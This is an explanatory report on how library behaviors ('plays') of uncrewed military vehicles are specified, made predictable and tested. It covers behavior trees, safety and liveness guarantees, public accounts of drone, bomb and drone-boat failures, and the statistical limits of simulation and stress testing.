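# Assuring that library behaviors of uncrewed vehicles execute predictably

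## What is a library behavior, and what would make its execution predictable?

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues note in *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration* that a US Army drone typically occupies two people on the ground, one to fly it and one to work its sensors. That arrangement does not scale to ten drones, let alone a hundred. With library behaviors, the operator doesn't steer but picks a predefined behavior from a list, and one or more vehicles carry it out. Such a behavior is called a play, and the approved set that a crew loads before a mission is called a playbook. Sometimes a preset condition triggers the play instead of a person. In the US Air Force's Golden Horde program, for example, networked weapons were to choose among preapproved plays after release.

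Armed forces already work this way, or are trying to. In a field experiment in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, with the swarm software that Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues describe in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). On Ukrainian cargo flights at the front, the operator marks an area on a map, software computes routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). An F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an uncrewed FQ-44 in flight, as Stassis reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026). The US Department of War is developing software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software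 to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

Researchers estimate how many similar robots one person can handle with a ratio called fan-out, (NT + IT) / IT, where NT is how long the operator can neglect a robot before its performance drops too far and IT is how long each interaction takes. A drone that can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of six. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the practical figure at eight to twelve robots. To get far beyond that, one command has to start many vehicles, and each has to run alone for long stretches. Most of the vehicles therefore fly unwatched most of the time, and the operator has to rely on what the play will do.

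### What lies beneath a play

Suppose a supply convoy has lost contact and one operator has three camera drones in the air. The operator outlines an area on the map and calls two plays in a row, first to search the area and then to escort the convoy.

Each play has parameters, such as the corners of the area, the search altitude, and the distance to keep from the trucks, which the operator fills in or leaves at their defaults. Each also has entry conditions, which must be true when it starts. Escort might require a confirmed sighting of the convoy and at least 40 percent battery in every drone. End conditions determine when the play is over. Search succeeds when a camera detects the convoy and fails if the drones cover the whole area without finding it. Contingency branches handle foreseeable problems, such as one drone dropping out, in which case the other two divide its share of the search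 area.

Kasmier and colleagues define a play as a plan that specifies roles and prescribes a pattern of intentional acts meant to achieve a goal reliably in a competitive setting. In their search and rescue example, one team member relays communications, another searches, and a third lifts equipment. Because the play refers to roles rather than particular aircraft, different teams can run it. Plays can also contain other plays, so a planner could store "search, then escort" as a single entry in the playbook.

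An operator who calls a play delegates a range of behaviors rather than a single path. Miller's *Trust and Delegation* (2014) illustrates this with the "Hail Mary" pass of American football, in which many players run far downfield and the quarterback throws to one of them. Infinitely many patterns of running and throwing count as that play, but a running play that gains just as much ground does not. The operator can narrow the range with further instructions, but this takes time, and specifying everything would amount to programming and lose the speed of calling a play.

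The software beneath the call is layered. In the swarm system of Taranta and colleagues, the top layer consists of tactics, which organize several vehicles. An "overhead scan" tactic, for example, divides an area into regions and sends drones to them. The next layer down consists of primitives, each of which belongs to a single robot, such as "move to this point while avoiding threats". Primitives use algorithms for fixing position, planning paths and avoiding obstacles, and a standard message protocol, MAVLink, carries the resulting commands to the vehicle's sensors and actuators. One primitive can interrupt another. If a drone meets a danger it cannot escape, another primitive may break off the move and engage the threat, which an operator who called for a scan might not expect.

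Some choices are made only when a behavior is called. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that play calling supported effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles in IMPACT, a US Air Force Research Laboratory control station. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes what happens when an IMPACT operator calls for air surveillance of a building. A software agent recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, a second program plots a route around no-fly zones, and a monitor alerts the operator if the vehicle is going to be late. The same call may send a different aircraft along a different route on another day.

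A vehicle's behavior can depend as much on parameters as on code. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes robot boats whose designers built complete strategies from stock behaviors for following waypoints, loitering and approaching another boat. They only set configuration parameters and wrote no new code. Two mandatory behaviors, one for staying inside the operating region and one for avoiding collisions, ran all the time. A wrong parameter value is as much a defect as a wrong line of code, and anyone who wants to show that a play works has to show it for every value an operator may enter.

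### Behavior trees

Many robots switch between behaviors using a behavior tree, a tree-shaped program that the computer re-reads at short intervals. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) traces the idea to the computer game industry. The root emits a signal, called a tick, at a fixed rate, perhaps ten times a second. The tick travels down from parent to child, and a node runs only if the tick reaches it. The node then returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent.

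The leaves of the tree are Actions and Conditions. An Action carries out a command and returns Running until it has finished or failed. A Condition checks a fact and immediately returns Success or Failure. The inner nodes direct the tick to their children. A Sequence (roughly, "and then") ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first one that returns Running or Failure, and returns that result to its parent. It returns Success only when all its children have succeeded. A Selector (roughly, "or else"), which the textbook calls a Fallback, stops at the first child that returns Running or Success, and fails only if every child fails.

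The operator's order fits in a very small tree:

```
Sequence
  Selector
    Condition: convoy in sight?
    Action:    search the area
  Action:      escort the convoy
```

At the first tick the Condition returns Failure, so the Selector moves on to the search Action, which returns Running. The Selector then returns Running too, and the Sequence stops there, so no tick reaches the escort Action. Some minutes later a camera detects the trucks. Now the Condition returns Success, the Selector succeeds without ticking the search Action, and the Sequence ticks its second child, the escort Action, which makes the drones form up on the convoy.

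Then the road enters a forest. At the next tick the Condition fails, so the tick goes to the search Action again, and the escort Action stops because it no longer receives ticks. All three drones turn away and resume the search pattern. Colledanchise and Ögren describe the same mechanism in a robot that is carrying a ball to a bin. When somebody knocks the ball out of its grip, the ticks return to the earlier step of approaching the ball. They call this reactivity and count it as one of the main strengths of behavior trees.

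A designer who does not want it can use a Sequence with memory, which records which children have succeeded and does not tick them again until the Sequence has finished. The drones in the forest would then continue the escort Action, steering by whatever estimate of the convoy's position they still had.

The older alternative is the finite state machine, a set of states with arrows showing which event leads from one state to another. Behavior trees and state machines can do the same things, but they differ in upkeep. An arrow transfers control one way, like a goto statement in an old computer program, whereas a tick always returns a result to the parent, like a function call. If every behavior must be able to interrupt every other, n states need n(n − 1) arrows, which is 20 for five behaviors and 90 for ten. An engineer who adds or removes a state has to recheck the arrows around it. The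 conditions on two arrows out of one state can also become true in the same cycle, so the designer must decide in advance which arrow takes priority. In a tree, the left-to-right order of the branches determines priority.

*Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) points out that behavior trees have no agreed formal semantics, so the same tree can behave differently under different software. For example, "Sequence" means the node without memory in the textbook, but the node with memory in the software library BehaviorTree.CPP. If an engineer copied the convoy tree from the textbook into BehaviorTree.CPP without changing the names, drones that would have gone back to searching would stay on the road. The paper also assumes that an Action can halt within one tick, but a quadcopter flying at 15 metres a second needs longer than a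 tenth-of-a-second tick to stop, even if its software reports that the Action has halted.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who call for predictable behavior may want any of four things, and a play can have one without the others.

Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output. Colledanchise and Ögren, in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*, model a behavior tree as a pair of functions, one giving the system's next state from its present state and the other giving the tree's return status (Running, Success or Failure). Such a tree is deterministic by construction. Engineers can therefore replay a recorded flight to find a fault. Determinism is less useful in the field, because the input includes every gust of wind, every flicker in the camera image and the exact moment each radio message arrives, and no two flights share all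 of these.

Bounded behavior means that the vehicle stays within stated limits, whatever else it does. A search pattern with random turns, which an enemy could not learn, is not deterministic, but it can still be bounded if the vehicle never leaves the permitted area.

A play has a known success rate if someone has calculated or measured the probability that it reaches its goal. Colledanchise and Ögren extend behavior trees by attaching probabilities to the outcomes of Actions and using them to compute the whole tree's chance of success and time to completion. If search succeeds on 90 percent of flights, escort succeeds on 95 percent, and the outcomes are independent, both succeed on about 86 percent. The outcomes probably are not independent here, since a long search drains the batteries that the escort needs.

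Foresight means that the operator can tell beforehand what the vehicles will do, and a fully deterministic play can fail to provide it. In the forest road example, the operator calls for an escort, sees the drones form up, and turns to other work. A minute later, all three drones are flying away from the trucks. Every node in the tree did what its designer specified, and a replay would show the same behavior every time. The operator is surprised because they took "then escort the convoy" to mean that the search was over, but the tree has no rule that ends the search for good.

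Rules outside the play can also cause surprises. Miller uses "backplane" to mean the unstated rules and priorities that shape how a subordinate carries out an order. People share many such rules, but drones have only a few, which engineers built into the control system before anyone added plays. For example, a drone may fly to a designated point when the control signal fails, or raise an alert when it has only enough fuel left to get home. If a ridge cuts off one drone's radio link during the escort, that drone leaves for the designated point, even though the escort play doesn't mention it. Miller expects the mixture of explicit orders and backplane rules to produce unexpected results in any system that is even moderately complex. One remedy he proposes is to warn the operator before a play starts if it will use up the fuel reserve.

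Spoken orders may make it harder for an operator to foresee what a vehicle will do. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes Anura, a voice and language interface from Primordial Labs. Speaking freely spares the operator a menu, but it adds a step in which the words must be matched to a behavior, and the match can be wrong. Training makes foresight easier, and the soldiers Kasmier and colleagues have in mind would drill with their plays much as a football team does. Because foresight depends on the operator as well as the software, analyzing the software alone cannot establish it.

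### Guarantees and their conditions

Engineers divide the properties they try to prove into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone leaving the permitted area or two drones coming within 30 metres of each other. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drones finding the convoy. Three drones that never take off satisfy both safety properties but fail the liveness property, so proving a play safe does little to show that it is useful. A single collision refutes a safety property, but no flight of finite length can refute "the drones eventually find the convoy", because they might have found it a minute later. Testers therefore add a deadline to the liveness property.

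Colledanchise and Ögren define each kind for behavior trees. A tree is safe, with respect to an obstacle region O and a set of starting states I, if every run that begins in I stays out of O. It is finite-time successful if every run that begins in a second set of states, its region of attraction, reaches the success region in finite time without first leaving the region of attraction. They illustrate safety with a drone whose tree is a Sequence of two parts, "guarantee altitude above 1000 ft" and then "perform mission". The mission part receives ticks only while the altitude part returns Success, so programmers can rewrite the mission without putting a bug into the part that keeps the drone off the ground. This design may reduce liveness, because a drone that keeps sinking to the limit will spend its time climbing.

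Both definitions begin with a set of starting states, and every guarantee about a play has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the property holds". For the escort play, the guarantee might be that if all three drones start within two kilometres of the convoy with at least 40 percent battery, the wind stays below 10 metres a second and the trucks stay below 60 kilometres an hour, then no two drones come within 30 metres of each other. In stronger wind the guarantee is still true, but it gives no information about how close the drones will come. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model is invalid when the real vehicle departs significantly from that model.

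A Condition node can check some of the example's assumptions, such as those about batteries and distances, at the moment of the call, but nothing on board can check that the wind will stay below 10 metres a second for the next half hour. Assumptions about the future belong to the operating domain, which is the range of weather, terrain, communications, traffic and opposition for which somebody has assured the behavior. The operator is partly responsible for keeping a play inside its domain.

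Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four further terms for the work of establishing all this. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation assesses whether it meets its users' needs, though engineers also use the word for checking how well a model represents reality. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system functions as intended. Certification determines whether the system conforms to a set of criteria for its class. For example, commercial aircraft must satisfy strict safety constraints under every failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

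The drones on the forest road show how a behavior can pass verification but fail validation. If the written requirement was "resume the search whenever the convoy is out of sight", the play passes verification. But if the convoy's commander needed drones overhead while the trucks were under the trees, the play fails validation, and further checking against the requirement would not reveal this.

Neither activity catches problems that arise from chaining plays if engineers examine only one play at a time. Search may be guaranteed to find the convoy before the batteries fall to 30 percent, while the guarantee for Escort may assume that they start at 40 percent or more. Both guarantees can be correct, but if Search ends with the batteries at 35 percent and the operator then calls Escort, no guarantee covers the three drones. Theorists have therefore looked for conditions under which one behavior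 always ends in a state that meets the entry conditions of the next.

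## How have library behaviors failed in tests and operations?

In the Golden Horde trials, the US Air Force tested weapons that could not act outside their playbook. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its contractors modified Small Diameter Bombs by adding a radio, a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers, and a processor with collaborative algorithms. Before takeoff, a mission planner loaded the rules of engagement, which constrained what the bombs were allowed to attack. Each play switched on or off when the group of bombs met preset conditions. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that more than a year into the program, the Air Force had not yet dropped a collaborative bomb and was still working out how to write the playbooks.

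On 15 December 2020 an F-16 released two of the bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), they opened a radio link with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The preloaded rules did not rank the jammer highest, so the bombs did not select it and together chose the two highest-ranked targets. But the bombs carried the wrong software load, and the guidance commands for those targets never reached the navigation system. Without new coordinates, the bombs hit a failsafe location.

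Scott's *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* calls this a partial success and instead attributes the failure to how target updates were passed between the bombs. The laboratory's account is more plausible, because the bombs had already agreed on targets by radio. If it is right, the plays and the rules worked, and the fault lay in the interface between the play and the vehicle. A simulation of the play alone would have shown two correctly chosen targets and no fault. The failsafe also worked, so the bombs stayed within bounds even though they did not reach their goal.

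The team corrected the software and checked it in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which runs real electronics while a computer simulates the flight. On 19 February 2021, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021).

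In the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target while they were in flight. Two bombs synchronized their attack on one location, and two others synchronized their attacks on two separate targets. The timing algorithm handled the new arrangement without a software change.

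None of the laboratory's three accounts lists the plays or the conditions that enabled them, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the playbook those twelve bombs used. The laboratory cancelled planned flights of a collaborative decoy and moved the work to Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs real weapons with virtual copies.

Other programs rarely use the word "play", but a routine that flies an aircraft home when its radio link drops is effectively a play, as is an automatic landing routine. Both kinds of routine have failed publicly.

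### Faults beneath the play

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed shortly after takeoff in California. Its maker, General Atomics, blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). These determine how the aircraft responds to a given movement of its control surfaces, so an autopilot that has them wrong will command too much or too little movement. The company and the Air Force investigated together (Defense One, 2026), and YFQ-42A flights resumed in late May with corrected software.

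The autopilot was new. General Atomics' president told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that it had made about 43 flights, while the company's standard autopilot, used on aircraft that do not maneuver hard, had flown close to 700,000 sorties. The public accounts do not mention a play, but any play called on that aircraft would have sent its orders through the same autopilot. Testing a play on a simulated aircraft with an autopilot that lacked this fault would not have revealed it.

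### Wrong values in a mission plan

The Global Hawk is a large, high-flying US surveillance aircraft that follows a plan loaded before takeoff. *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the program's flight tests, describes how one left the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 6 December 1999. A temperature problem in its avionics bay cut the mission short, and the command to return early put the aircraft into contingency mode. Because of heavy air traffic, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed normally, but nobody had validated the plan's taxi commands, which had the aircraft accelerate and turn right, as it would after takeoff. The commanded taxi speed was 155 knots, according to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*. The aircraft ended up in the desert with its nose in the sand.

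In this case, testing the behavior alone would have been enough to reveal the fault. One simulated run of the secondary plan with the values loaded for that mission would have shown the aircraft racing off the runway, though a test of the taxi software with another mission's values would have missed it. RAND's account helps explain why nobody made that run. Planning a single mission took weeks or months, and the test staff were working on five or more at once. Each contingency plan added more commands to check, including some that the aircraft would probably never use.

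After the accident, the program changed how it validated mission plans. The Air Force stopped test flights until March 2000 and moved responsibility for the testing from the contractor to its own flight test center.

### Faults in the logic

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its radio link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. It was programmed to return to base but instead veered northwest into restricted airspace near Washington, and the operators regained control only after switching to another ground station (FlightGlobal, 2010). The Navy attributed the failure to a "software anomaly".

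The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives a likely cause for the failure. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as its lost-link routine was about to start, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. It still broadcast a lost-communications code to air traffic control, so only part of its lost-link response ran. The article also describes an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety protocols. Its operators could not regain control, and a crewed US fighter shot it down before it crossed the border.

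If the account of the Fire Scout is right, two events occurred almost simultaneously and the software prioritized the wrong one. Engineers who tested the routine by cutting the link while nobody was sending commands would have seen it work every time. If the vulnerable moment lasts a tenth of a second and the operator sends one command a minute, about one link loss in 600 would trigger the fault, and few test programs cut the link 600 times. FlightGlobal later reported that the Navy restricted the helicopter's operations and changed the software, and that the Fire Scout returned to flight on 10 October.

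The British Army's Watchkeeper drone has crashed both because it registered a landing while still airborne and because it failed to register one after touching down. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) explains that the flight computer infers touchdown from altitude and acceleration. The drone also has a nosewheel switch, but it only keeps the radar and laser from transmitting after landing. In October 2014, the crew of one Watchkeeper doubted that its laser altimeter would work properly over a wet runway and overrode the checks that could have aborted the landing. FlightGlobal reported that the computer then registered a touchdown too early in turbulent air.

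A second Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) notes that the computer has full authority over the flying controls, and that operators can influence them only by sending it commands. The head of the Defence Safety Authority wrote that the flawed logic still carried "an undefined safety risk" unless somebody could show that no other conditions would produce a false touchdown. No number of successful landings can show that, because a later landing may encounter different gusts.

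The opposite error occurred in June 2018, when a Watchkeeper landed long and its computer failed to register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the automatic abort powered up the engine and took the aircraft back into the air. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree (Forces News, 2019). The Ministry of Defence said it had taken action on the problems. Adjusting a single threshold cannot fix both errors, because a rule that accepts weaker evidence of touchdown will miss fewer landings but register more false ones.

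Simulations with gusts, a wet runway and a late touchdown might have revealed both errors, which would not have appeared in a simulated landing in smooth air at the right spot. After two more Watchkeeper crashes in 2017, a former head of the safety authority criticized the manufacturer and the ministry for "not making the most of simulation", according to Janes.

### Commands and surroundings that the designers did not expect

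On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with the drone's engine in neutral and its autonomy mode off. The autonomy mode then came on, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) that Isegoria (2026) reprints. That mode required the drone to stay 80 metres away from every other object, including the support boat towing it. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side in front of the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned back toward the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third crew pulled the first captain out of the water.

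A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. This was the immediate cause, but the specification was also at fault. The stand-off rule made sense in open water but was impossible to satisfy under tow, and the specification did not stop it from running there. An entry condition such as "no towline attached" would have done so. Testing the rule by itself in open water would not have revealed the problem. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Both changes make autonomy less likely to start under tow, but the boat would still behave the same way if it did.

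The following month, in another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and a second hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported in August 2025. A trial with a single boat might have produced the stall but could not have produced the collision. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this incident and the previous month's involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, whose software was running on the boat that capsized its towboat.

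Stopping is a common failsafe, but it works only if a stationary boat is safe. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a May 2025 Navy exercise in which drone boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled while the Navy was trying to launch 30 of them. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore.

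A crew can also lose an aircraft when all its automatic routines run as designed. On 6 August 2021, a ground workstation locked up, and an RQ-4B, a later Global Hawk, headed home to Grand Forks, North Dakota, on a preprogrammed route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, the pilot should have cut the ground link before the aircraft reached the start of its approach. Because the link was still open, the aircraft did not descend as planned and began its missed-approach route, which is used to go around for another landing attempt.

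A second crew then took over for the landing. Their pilot overrode the altitude instead of commanding a new route, which left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high, and neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed. They also did not know that the missed-approach logic required them to start a new route after the aircraft crossed the final approach point for the second time. The aircraft overshot the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles north of the runway. Investigators blamed the pilot's commands and the instructor's failure to correct them, and the Air Force's public summary includes no remedy. Finding this problem in testing would have required a trial with ordinary crews, who might have misunderstood the logic in the same way. Tests of the return and missed-approach routes could not have revealed it.

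In March 1999, some months before the taxi accident, the Global Hawk program lost an aircraft to an unexpected signal. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, who were preparing for a later exercise, transmitted the flight termination code as a test without knowing that a Global Hawk was flying over the neighboring test range. The aircraft received the code and, in RAND's words, "responded exactly as designed". At 60,000 feet, about its cruising altitude, a Global Hawk has a line of sight to transmitters some 480 kilometres away, and the Air Force's rules for sharing radio frequencies did not account for that range.

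The operating domain had tacitly included only one range that might send the code, so the fault lay outside it. A test of the termination behavior would have confirmed that it worked. The crash cost an estimated $45 million and destroyed the program's only integrated set of sensors. The Air Force changed its frequency procedures afterward.

### A thin and selective record

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the organizations that had them, or from anonymous sources. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on the 2018 Watchkeeper crash 13 months later, after a freedom-of-information request, and removed passages to protect relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests. After the capsizing in California, a Navy command acknowledged an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had caused it,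 according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

Civil investigators can be more open. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings after an uncrewed US research vessel and a pleasure boat collided on Lake Erie. It found that the research vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring, and it called for new rules (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

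Sources can describe the cause of even a well-documented accident differently. RAND attributes the Global Hawk's run into the desert to a failure of mission planning, *Air Force: Software Glitch Caused Global Hawk UAV Mishap* (Liang, 2000) attributes it to software, and Aviation Week attributes it to a mistaken command. All three refer to the same bad taxi instruction, but someone counting accidents by cause could list it under any of the three.

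No one publishes how often crews call library behaviors without incident, so nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether drone boats are less reliable than drone aircraft. Almost all the cases come from tests and exercises, so they also provide little evidence of how well these behaviors work against an enemy who jams radios and sets traps.

The taxi accident is the only one of these failures that a routine test of the behavior alone would clearly have prevented. A list of failures understates how useful such tests are, because engineers usually fix the faults that tests catch before the behavior reaches the field, and no accident report follows. The faults that get through are mostly ones that the tests could not catch or that nobody tested for.

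## How much can simulation and test flights show?

Testers usually try a new play in stages before putting it on the vehicle that will carry it in the field. Each stage replaces something simulated with something real and makes each run more expensive. Colosseum, the test environment that replaced the Golden Horde bomb drops, includes most of these stages. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* lists simulation with the real software, simulation with the real electronics, flights on stand-in drones, and tests that mix live and simulated players.

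### From software to live flight

The most basic test runs the play's own code on an ordinary computer while other programs simulate the vehicle, the weather and the enemy. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation part of Colosseum for a competition among eight teams, each writing software for cooperating cruise missiles. The simulated opponent was a regional air defense with long-range and short-range missile systems, early-warning radars and jammers, split into sectors under separate commanders (Johns Hopkins APL, 2021). A common interface advanced the simulation one step at a time, sending sensor data to each team's software and returning its commands. APL prepared to run hundreds to thousands of rounds of this battle, which would be hard to stage even once on a test range.

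Hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs the code on the vehicle's own electronics, which begins to expose faults in timing and in the links between components. A path planner that needs 20 milliseconds on a desktop may need 150 on a small flight computer, longer than the 100 milliseconds between ticks of a behavior tree. This stage could have revealed the wrong software load in the first Golden Horde drop, but only if the testers had run the exact load for that flight.

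A surrogate is a cheap drone that flies the play's code in place of the real vehicle. Test flights expose the code to gusts, radio dropouts and satellite-navigation errors that nobody thought to program into the simulation. Sprague (2021) reported in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* that winners of the Colosseum competitions would fly on drones in 2022. But success on a powered drone does not establish that a gliding bomb can fly what the play commands, because the bomb has no engine to climb back and try again.

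Testers can also fly a real vehicle against opponents that exist only in a computer. Engineers call such a mix live-virtual-constructive. The live players are real vehicles and crews, the virtual ones are people in simulators, and the constructive ones are computer-generated. APL developed a system called TACE for these tests. Scheidt, who works there, says it measures how an autonomous vehicle performs in a mixed environment and keeps it from breaking the range's safety rules. Lutz, also of APL, describes joining TACE to AFRL's autonomy software so that ranges could test a wide variety of systems on low-cost vehicles. The vehicle really flies and reacts in such a test, but if the test system gives it the position of an imaginary radar, the test doesn't show whether its own sensors would have detected a real one.

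Only a live flight of the real system combines the airframe, the sensors, the autopilot and the library behavior, but testers get fewer live flights than any other kind of test run. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) notes that US military ranges can carry out only a very limited number of live tests, while the systems they test grow more complex.

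### What a clean record supports

Suppose that a play fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

Three hundred clean runs support a claim of a failure rate below 1 percent, and 30,000 support a claim of a rate below 0.01 percent. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6 percent. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count of runs restarts at zero.

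Live programs seldom run enough tests to support a claim of a low failure rate. Even if all three Golden Horde drops had gone perfectly, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below 63 percent. Counting the twelve bombs separately would be misleading, because bombs in the same drop share their software, weather and mission plan. If the 43 or so flights of the YFQ-42A's new autopilot had all been free of failures, they would have supported a bound of about 7 percent. If the fault in the Fire Scout's lost-link routine really occurred in one link loss in 600, the routine would have had about a 61 percent chance of passing 300 randomly timed tests. Testers would have needed about 1,800 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault.

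Testing takes impractically long for the most demanding reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

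One shortcut is to plot how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs and then extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

This argument applies only partly to software-only simulation, because many copies can run at once, each faster than real time. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete them in 125 days. Someone would still have to check every outcome, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

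The bigger obstacle is that the runs may not resemble operations. The bound applies only to the mixture of weather, commands, faults and opponents from which the testers drew their runs. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, a simulator would have to include every dangerous event that happens more often than that, even staff at another base transmitting a termination code. No engineer can list all these events, so simulation cannot support the claim.

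### Counting the combinations

A playbook of 20 plays contains 380 ordered pairs of different plays and 6,840 ordered triples. Allowing repeats, such as "search, escort, search", brings the triples to 8,000.

To support a claim that each of the 6,840 triples fails less than 1 percent of the time, testers need about 2 million runs without a failure. At 20 minutes a run in real time, that takes 78 years on one computer or four weeks on a thousand. Adding three wind strengths, three levels of jamming and three kinds of opponent multiplies the work by 27, which takes the thousand computers two years. These runs still don't vary the parameters the operator enters or the moment when one play switches to the next.

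Drawing sequences at random, in the proportions in which crews are likely to call them, needs fewer runs. Three hundred runs without a failure support a 1 percent bound on the average failure rate, however many plays the playbook contains. But the average can be low even if one sequence always fails. If all 6,840 triples are equally likely and one of them always fails, 300 random runs will miss it about 96 percent of the time. The proportions also have to be guessed for a new playbook that no crew has used.

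### Searching for failures

Random sampling spends most of its runs on flights that go well. Engineers can instead write a program that steers the simulation toward trouble.

Adaptive stress testing searches simulated flights for the most likely way the system under test could fail. At every step, a search program picks the next random disturbance, such as a gust or another pilot's turn. A flight that ends in failure adds a large reward to the program's score. If the flight ends safely, the miss distance is subtracted instead, so near misses score higher than wide ones. The program also adds the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, which lowers the score more for less probable disturbances. As a result, the most likely path to failure scores highest. The program doesn't need access to the system's internal workings because it can control the disturbances through the simulator's random-number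 seeds.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. Because the search looks for the worst that can happen from each starting position, the 18 percent is not a failure rate. Random simulation of 75 million encounters, also cited in the article, gave a near-collision rate with ACAS X of about 3.6 in 10,000. In the other 82 encounters, nobody could tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had failed to find one.

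With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same climb rate and approached one another without separating vertically. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and the pairwise messages contradicted each other. The developers already knew of the problem, but tests with two aircraft could not have exposed it.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for cases in which only one of them failed. This method would suit a team checking a revised play against the old version. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 flight histories in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only its predecessor did. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used a similar search on software that predicts an aircraft's path.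 They found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with.

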